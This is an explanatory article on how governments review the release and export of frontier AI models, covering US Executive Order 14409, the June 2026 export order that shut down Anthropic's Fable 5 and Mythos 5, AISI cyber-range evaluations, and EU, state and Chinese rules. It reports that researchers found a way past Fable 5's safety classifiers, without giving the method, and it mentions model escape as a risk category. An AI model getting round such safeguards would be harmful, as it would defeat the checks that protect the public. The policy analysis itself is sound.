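# Government review standards for releasing or exporting frontier AI models

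## What it means for a government to review a model's release or export

A government reviews an AI model's release or export when an official body decides whether the developer may make the model available to other people, or to foreigners in particular. Regulators have made such decisions about drugs, aircraft and weapons for decades. The United States began reviewing AI models this way in 2026, largely under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

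Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training a model produces its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, which are stored as a very large file. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run a copy of the model and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Releasing a model means making it available outside its developer. The developer can either publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", or keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests and get answers through a website or a programming interface (an API).

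For a reviewer (the government body that decides), the main difference between published weights and remote access is how much can be undone after a mistake. A developer can take down the download page for published weights, but it cannot recall the copies people already have. With remote access, the developer can shut the model off. In June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models, the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality and turned both models off for everyone. Shutting off a model does not take back the answers users already have, and a rival may have used those answers to train its own model (a practice called distillation). It also does not disable a stolen copy of the weights.

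### Release and export

Export is a narrower, legal term for a transfer abroad, or to a foreign person, that export-control law covers. Opening a model to American citizens only would be a release but not an export, while a developer that sent the weights to its own data centre in another country might export them without releasing anything. US law also treats handing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". The June order likewise covered foreign nationals in the country as well as those abroad.

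Whether remote use of a model counts as an export is disputed. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that export rules already cover software and technical data, but that their drafters had in mind separate transfers of an identifiable item. A model that answers anyone at any hour fits that description poorly. The export could be the weights (which never leave the server), each act of answering, or the capability itself.

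Older government guidance supports the view that no export takes place. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs most export licensing, used to advise that a company renting out computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau departed from that advice in November 2026 for advanced chips that foreign companies use remotely. The new rule concerns rented chips and does not settle whether an export occurs when a foreigner only queries someone else's model. A government lawyer could still argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology.

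The same rule deleted the only entry on the control list written specifically for model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the government never enforced the Biden-era regulation that contained this entry. The deletion reduced the written rules on exporting weights in the same year that officials first used export powers against a model.

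### Approval, testing, notification and orders

Governments can involve themselves in a release in several ways, and public debate often runs them together.

Under prior approval, or licensing, the developer may not release a model until the reviewer agrees, so a reviewer who does nothing blocks the release. No US federal law requires this for AI models in general. Several bills in Congress would require evaluation before deployment, but none had passed by late 2026, when the lawyer Jonathan Tam surveyed them in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

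In voluntary testing, a developer lets government experts test its model before launch, then decides whether to release it and how to respond to their findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models this way. The US scheme under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is also voluntary and offers agencies up to 30 days of early access.

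Notification rules require developers to disclose information but not to wait for approval. New York's RAISE Act is an example. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that, from January 2027, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can fine companies that fail to disclose this information.

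The June 2026 order was issued after the model's release. Unlike a licence, such an order applies to a model already in use, and the government has to act first. Customers who have built their work around the model suddenly lose access to it.

These categories describe legal powers, but a developer also has to consider incentives. Declining a voluntary test looks risky if the agencies offering it can also forbid the company, at short notice, to serve foreigners. For this reason, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the American scheme a "de facto" licensing system, and a legal commentary on Mondaq also doubts how voluntary it is. The best reply is that the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance, and a company that declines the test breaks no rule in the order. The scheme can be legally voluntary and still put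 pressure on developers, but the order's wording can't settle how much pressure they feel in practice.

### What every review has to settle

Whatever its legal form, a review has to answer six questions. If nobody writes the answers down, officials decide case by case. A draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026 answers all six, at least in part. The table is based on Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), except for the scope in the first row, which comes from the policy framework on which Anthropic based the bill.

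| Question | Answer in the draft bill |
|---|---|
| What does the review cover? | Developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Who must prove what? | The Commerce Department must make the case for stopping a model |
| How strongly? | It must point to a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control |
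| On whose evidence? | The developer tests and reports; outside evaluators registered with the department review the developer and its models |
| By when? | Evaluators must report an imminent risk within 72 hours |
| With what recourse? | Only a federal judge in Washington can halt the model, at the department's request |

Anthropic has an interest in these answers because it received the June order. The bill would make another such order much harder to issue. Baker Botts also observes that no incident the leading laboratories have recently disclosed has come near the stated level of harm. The department would therefore have to argue from forecasts and test results, and judges may differ on how strictly to read "foreseeable".

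### Threshold, burden and deference

The second, third and fourth rows of the table rest on ideas from the law of evidence that people easily confuse.

The evidential threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the reviewer may approve, or before it may refuse. A shop assistant who sells wine to anyone who looks old enough applies a low threshold, while one who insists on a passport applies a high one and will turn away some adults.

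The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short of the threshold. Suppose a landlord wants to keep part of a tenant's deposit because of a stained carpet, and nobody photographed the carpet on moving day. The tenant gets the money back if the landlord has to prove that the tenant caused the stain, but loses it if the tenant has to prove that the stain was already there. Nobody fully understands a new AI model, so who carries the burden can decide the outcome of the review.

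Deference means accepting another body's judgement without deciding the question independently, and it comes in degrees. A pharmacist who fills a prescription defers to the doctor by not re-examining the patient, but she will call if the dose looks ten times too high.

Deference can occur at three points in a model review. One is when the reviewer defers to the applicant, usually the developer, by accepting the company's own test results as given. The developer knows the model better than anyone, which is a good reason to rely on its results, but a serious objection is that it wants the model approved.

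A reviewer can also defer to another agency. Executive Order 14409 has the Director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence service, determine which models count as "covered frontier models", and other participating agencies work from that finding. When the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the November 2026 chip rule, it went beyond deferring and came close to taking instructions. Its own announcement, as WilmerHale quotes it, called the text "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

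Finally, a court defers to the reviewer when the judge asks only whether the agency acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether its decision was right. American courts may soon have to decide how much to defer. Mondaq reports that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over the June directive, saying that its Canadian teams' loss of access significantly hurt the business.

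Each of these forms of deference may be sensible on its own, but together they can leave a gap in the review. If the court trusts the agency, the agency trusts a sister agency, and the sister agency trusts the company, then the decision rests on one test that the company ran on its own product and that no outsider has checked.

### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can approve a model that turns out to be dangerous, or block or delay one that was safe. With the same evidence, a reviewer who applies a stricter standard of proof will approve fewer dangerous models but block or delay more safe ones, so reducing both errors requires better evidence.

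Hoefer compares two theories of control to show the harm of restricting too much or too little. On the incremental-risk theory, the government should restrict a model only if it materially expands what an adversary could already do with other tools. Restricting a capability that is available everywhere hurts American firms and their allies and denies a determined adversary very little. On the capability theory, a sensitive capability is reason enough for control, even if other tools already offer it. The best argument for this theory is that nobody can "un-export" a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of novelty may act too late. Hoefer plausibly adds that agencies will drift towards the capability theory because it is easier to administer, since the incremental-risk theory requires officials to know what every rival model in the world can do.

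The method of release changes this balance. Wrongly approving the publication of weights is a permanent error, while the harm from wrongly approving remote access is limited to what users do before the access ends. A government that wrongly blocks a model can later lift the restrictions, and the Commerce Department lifted its June controls after 18 days. But customers can't use the model in the meantime, including defenders who would have used it to find and repair holes in their own software.

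A refusal also doesn't keep a capability out of the world permanently. Through most of 2025, AISI measured open-weight models as trailing closed ones by 6 to 10 months, so a reviewer that blocks a closed model is mostly delaying the capability's spread. How much the delay helps depends on whether anyone uses it to patch systems before comparable weights become freely available.

### Why the question became practical in 2026

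For years, government reviews of model releases and exports were largely hypothetical because the models could not do enough damage to justify them. The models' capacity for damage has grown most measurably in cyberattacks, where AISI's tests have recorded the increase.

AISI's simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level ones. A year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It also became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result applied only to weakly protected targets.

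AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, measures the length of task, in human expert time, that models complete four times out of five. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models exceeded that trend. Results at the top of the scale are uncertain because they rest on six long tasks that the newest models nearly always solved. The page also reports that a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, finished the "The Last Ones" range in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that the earlier version could not. Approving a model by name may therefore cover a more capable version than the one the reviewer tested.

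AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with modern security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI had expected no public model to complete the range in 2026. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 out of 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 out of 11, while their predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

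The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such requests, no security team was watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking in. The router error weakens any claim about getting in from outside, but it does less to explain the jump between generations, since GPT-5.6 Sol could not finish at all. However, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling". Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that the newest models can perhaps, even probably, breach some British ones unaided. He expects open-weight models to have the same ability during 2027.

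A reviewer can have little time to act before a model launches. According to Diario TI, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November, and the public learned the test results about two weeks later.

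## What brings a model under review

A fact about the model, its developer or how people will use it triggers a review. Lawmakers and officials have tried five triggers. Each covers different models, and some give a developer far more warning than others. Warning matters because training a frontier model takes months, and a company that learns of a review only at launch may already have promised the model to customers.

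| Trigger | Where governments have used it | Can a developer predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act; California and New York laws | Yes, usually before training starts |
| Measured capability | Executive Order 14409 | Only by asking the government, because the benchmark is classified |
| Entry on an export-control list | The withdrawn US AI Diffusion Rule | Largely |
| Opening a service to the public | China | Yes, though not how long clearance will take |
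| Order to a single company | The US order against Anthropic in June 2026 | No |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Engineers estimate it for a language model by multiplying the number of parameters (its weights) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text), and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the threshold of 10²⁶ in several American policy texts.

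The American figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs of that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same number.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) explains that lawmakers like compute because a developer can measure it, knows it before training begins, and can reach a high figure only with expensive hardware. She calls it a screen rather than a definition of risk, because a developer can stay just under the threshold and better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations.

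DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, supports her argument. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek then trained V3 further to produce R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best public model on mathematics. A compute threshold can also catch a very large model that has no dangerous skills.

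De Mooy also objects that a little training after the main run can change what a model does without pushing it over the threshold. This is only partly right about California, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total. But if a small amount of extra training adds a dangerous skill to a model well below 10²⁶, the total barely rises and the law still doesn't cover the model.

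The EU AI Act deals with some of these faults by allowing exceptions to its compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", but the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or reach are comparable. This covers models that a fixed threshold would miss, but developers below the threshold can't be certain that the systemic-risk rules don't apply to them.

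### What developers file in Europe, California and New York

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive while the model is still in training. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a model above the threshold from these duties.

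The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, specifies the documents companies write to meet these duties. A company that signs it writes a safety framework covering all its models and a Model Report for each one, giving the results of its risk assessment and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission's AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the report up to 15 business days later. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

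The developer doesn't have to wait for a reply, and the AI Office may receive the report on the day of the launch, so European control mostly comes afterwards. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations and fine developers, and it can require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

California also relies on disclosure. Under SB 53, a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. If the developer earns more than $500 million a year, it must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and include a summary of its risk assessment in the transparency report. The revenue test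 exempts start-ups from these additional duties, even if their models are very capable.

New York came closer to a release standard. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, leaving developers with a duty to publish and report.

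### Executive Order 14409, step by step

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do. It can catch a small model with a dangerous skill, but only if officials have chosen the right skills to look for and have tests good enough to find them. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, covers only "advanced cyber capabilities" (Section 3, Federal Register text), so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

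The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the scheme. Three agencies lead the work: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks. They must consult the president's science adviser, the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity.

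These agencies first develop a classified benchmarking process and the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the NSA then makes "such a determination" after consulting the other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold for all models, deciding whether each model meets it, or both. *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, interprets it as giving the Director the final decision on which models qualify.

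Every step is voluntary for the developer. It can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect its confidential information and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then jointly choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

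The order places the 30 days before a model's release to "other trusted partners", though press summaries usually place them before public release. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives critical infrastructure companies as an example of such partners. Government experts would see the model before these partners do, and the public might wait longer still.

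The order sets no standard that a model must pass and gives agencies no power to refuse a model. Section 3(c) rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, but it applies only to Section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws, so the Commerce Department could order Anthropic to restrict two models later the same month without contradicting the order. Section 5 also gives no one a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer whose model the agencies kept for six weeks could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit.

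Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that the president abandoned in May had a 90-day window, and an early version would have made review mandatory. When he signed the shorter text, the White House stressed its limits, writing in a post that PBS quotes, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models."

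The order won some support from people who dislike regulation. Victoria Espinel, head of the industry group Business Software Alliance, welcomed its "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called it a step in the right direction, but worried that it is vague about how models are chosen. He also warned that officials could use their say over early access against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic, for example, was already suing over the Defense Department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

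The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could instead catch too little, because major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems gives attackers a target.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The order gives a secondary role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office with the most experience of this work. CAISI is part of NIST and was called the US AI Safety Institute under Biden. In August 2024 it made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after public release. The agreements covered only companies willing to sign, and the Congressional Research Service points out that they didn't provide for public transparency about the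 tests.

CAISI nevertheless published some of its findings, including a September 2025 comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones that outside researchers could examine and dispute. That practice seems to have ended. ValueTheMarkets' *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* reports that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its evaluations for national security reasons. De Mooy says the instruction came in the days after the order, and also describes it as reported but unconfirmed.

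Under the order, NIST is consulted on the framework, and the NSA Director decides which models it covers. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a standards body does, and it can use classified intelligence. But it rarely explains its decisions, and developers now have to predict them.

### What is known of the withheld framework

An unnamed White House official told Axios that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation, also from an unnamed official. On 4 August, staff went through the document with AI companies at the White House. Three unnamed sources told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

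Nearly everything outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who spoke anonymously after that meeting. According to the sources in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that are among the most advanced and pose a risk to national security. It doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several offices carry out the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

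The same sources described high-security storage and detailed logs of everyone who uses a model during the review. "Employees" would have limited access, but Axios doesn't specify whose employees. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework also restricts a company's internal use of an unreleased model, a restriction the order doesn't mention.

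The most consequential reported term exempts open models. Axios' unnamed sources said the framework also rules out any reading that would restrict open models after their release. Mitchell (2026), writing in *SCOOP* and also relying on unnamed sources, adds that officials told companies the framework might later cover open models.

On these accounts, the same model could be covered or exempt depending on whether its developer plans to keep the weights or publish them. The exemption would leave open releases unreviewed, although they are the only kind that nobody can undo. The best argument for it is that a voluntary American scheme can't reach Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers whose open models worry US officials most, so including open models would mainly slow down their American competitors. But the exemption would also leave no check on an American company that publishes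 the weights of a dangerous model.

Government documents confirm a few points without relying on anonymous sources. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of withheld records that the government sent the group on 30 October. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Another 28 are messages to AI laboratories that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal.

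The earliest of those messages is from 25 June, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the date on the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies may release products and which customers get access. The messages support the complaint about customers, at least for early access. Nothing in the list shows that the framework gives officials the power to forbid a release.

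### Secrecy and the firms that have read the rules

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which attacks American officials fear most. Mitchell's sources gave national security as one reason for withholding the framework and said the document was still changing. The government has a commercial reason for withholding the lists of partners, since it says it derived them from confidential customer lists that it received for national security purposes.

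These reasons are weaker for the rules of the process. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell, although he accepted that officials might have good reasons to classify the benchmark. The order classifies only the benchmarking. De Mooy proposes publishing the trigger and classifying the method, as export regulators did for decades when they published key lengths for encryption and performance limits for computers. A developer could then tell whether its model needed a review without seeing the tests.

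The government has gone further than that distinction would allow and withheld the whole framework, citing national security and an exemption that protects internal deliberation and legal advice. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, argued to Mitchell that a final agency decision is a "textbook" public record. His argument is strong against the deliberation claim if the July document is final, but it doesn't address the national security claim. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on either claim by early November.

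Critics from left and right also object that secrecy favours the companies included in the discussions. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter from more than two dozen organisations, ranging from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), quoted by Semafor, calls sharing the parameters of the review "a fundamental responsibility" of government.

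Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large laboratories have a competitive advantage because only they have read the rules. They can prepare secure storage and schedule launches around the review, while other companies may learn the rules late or lose customers to a rival whose model looks government-approved.

Reports differ on who was excluded. Stan reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out, while Fortune (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that "a variety of smaller companies" attended the meeting alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. Many small developers have no model near the state of the art, so the framework would not apply to them. The disadvantage is greatest for a closed developer just behind the leaders, which can't tell whether the framework will cover its next model.

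Security firms and other would-be customers have a similar problem, because they can't tell what they would have to do to get access. De Mooy puts the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100 and notes that the government has published no eligibility criteria.

### Control lists and the AI Diffusion Rule

An export-control list contains the items that need a licence before they leave the country. The US list briefly included model weights under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights almost anywhere, with exceptions for companies based in a group of close allies.

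The entry did not cover published weights. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the most powerful published model, so the threshold would have risen whenever a stronger open model appeared. This was a sensible concession to the incremental-risk theory, because restricting weights achieves little when anyone can download better ones.

A developer could have predicted fairly well whether the rule would apply to its model from its compute and the state of open models. The rule would have covered a company that copied its weights to its own data centre abroad, even if no customer used them. It would not have covered a release to Americans only. Because the rule dealt with the transfer of weights, it was unclear whether it covered foreigners who query a model on an American server, and it is still disputed whether such remote use is an export.

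Nobody ever had to apply for a licence under the entry. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. The entry remained until the chip rule of November 2026 deleted it. The department can still act against a particular transfer, but developers no longer have an entry written for model weights to check.

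### Registration before public service in China

Since August 2023, China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have required a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service can shape public opinion or mobilise people, whatever the size of the model. Officials interpret this to cover most public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and its provincial offices handle the filings. They test a model before adding the service to the public register, so in practice the filing works much like a licence.

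A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 shows the kind of proof required. The risks it covers include content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial rights. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should not answer. A company can therefore practise for the test, which American officials want to prevent by classifying theirs.

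China requires a review when a company is about to offer a service to the public, so companies can easily foresee it. The requirement covers small models that would fall below any compute threshold. But it exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China, and publishing weights on a foreign website for anyone to download may not count as offering a public service in China. The assessment concentrates on what a chatbot may say, so a model could pass with an excellent score and still be very good at breaking into networks.

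### Voluntary access in Britain and Australia

British law doesn't require companies to submit models for review. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies and several governments agreed to work together on testing models before release, and AISI has relied on such cooperation since. It has access to the models that companies choose to share, and it can test open-weight models once they are public. It can't delay a launch if it finds something alarming.

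The secret American framework could affect this arrangement, because most of the models AISI wants to see come from American companies. Axios reported that nobody outside knew whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, and Conner still listed the question as open in October. But AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the framework had not stopped OpenAI from sharing models with AISI before release.

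Australia considered firmer rules before turning to a similar approach. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including the most capable general-purpose models. It set the proposal aside in its National AI Plan of December 2025, choosing to rely on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators.

### Orders to a single company

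US export law also allows the Commerce Department to send a single company an "is-informed letter", a private notice that it needs a licence for a stated item or transaction. The department doesn't have to define a class of models first, so it can respond to a capability that no list or threshold covers. It can also act after launch, if users find something that testers missed.

The same flexibility makes such orders almost impossible to predict. Developers have no published threshold to consult, and De Mooy points out that Anthropic's customers had no warning in June. Such an order also depends on officials noticing the problem in time.

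### Bills that would create a power to block release

Congress could replace these improvised powers with a statute, but the proposals differ in how far they would let the government stop a model. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, goes further than most. It would set up a Department of Energy testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and bar developers from deploying them unless they complied with it. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill would penalise developers that withhold a model or information from the programme, but it would not require models to reach a particular safety score.

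The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would also require evaluation before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service, but it focuses on discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 was still a discussion draft in July. De Mooy says it combines transparency duties, independent audits and security testing, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after a report of a serious incident.

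People also disagree about who should run the review. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. She told Nolan that AI governance belongs where it "can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus. The states have an interest too, since a federal law might displace their own. The law firm Pillsbury wrote in June that a bipartisan discussion draft would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

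None of the bills that would require evaluation before deployment had passed by late 2026. Any bill that hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

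## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government used export law to stop an AI model that the public was already using. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first enforcement of export controls over access to an AI model. The Commerce Department sent its letters to the company privately, so outsiders know them mostly from copies that reporters saw.

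Some accounts confuse the three Anthropic models involved. In April, Anthropic gave a limited group of companies and institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model AISI tested in the spring. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic warned that the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities made wider distribution too risky. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

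The June order named only the two newer models, but one reported motive for it, a worry that a Mythos partner had links to China, probably concerns the April model. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, a post by the blogger thezvi, cites a report in The Verge that traced this worry to an incident some weeks before the order.

### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block harmful requests or answers. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the limit would still be far from anything dangerous. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private firms and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch. None found a universal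 bypass, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Executive Order 14409 was then a week old, and the agencies had not yet built the voluntary scheme through which the model might have been examined.

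On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

An official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which it did not specify. Anthropic kept them running. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. Some later accounts, including Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), say Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply with the letter, but Axios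 reported that the deadline came with the earlier phone call.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Its main requirement was that Anthropic, "until further notice", get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report). Lutnick explained how to apply and threatened civil and criminal penalties, but gave no reason for the restriction.

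US export rules don't count permanent residents as foreign persons, so the letter covered fewer people than the phrase "foreign nationals" suggests. It still covered many of Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' status in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Lutnick may have intended this result. The Wall Street Journal, as thezvi quotes it, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick on a call that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and that Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The Journal's sources were unnamed people familiar with the call. If their account is accurate, Commerce used a power over transfers to foreigners to take a product away from Americans too.

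### The is-informed letter

The order was an is-informed letter, a private notice that Commerce can send to one company without proposing a rule or collecting public comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers suspected of weapons work, and a broader public rule often follows.

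These letters work quickly, which is useful when a shipment is about to leave. Publishing a proposed rule would warn the buyer and give the seller months to complete the deal. But the June letter was far broader than usual, since it covered every foreign person instead of a few suspect customers.

Commerce also issued the order without the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications go through. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). This meant that no other department had to agree that the evidence was good enough.

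### Two accounts of the bypass

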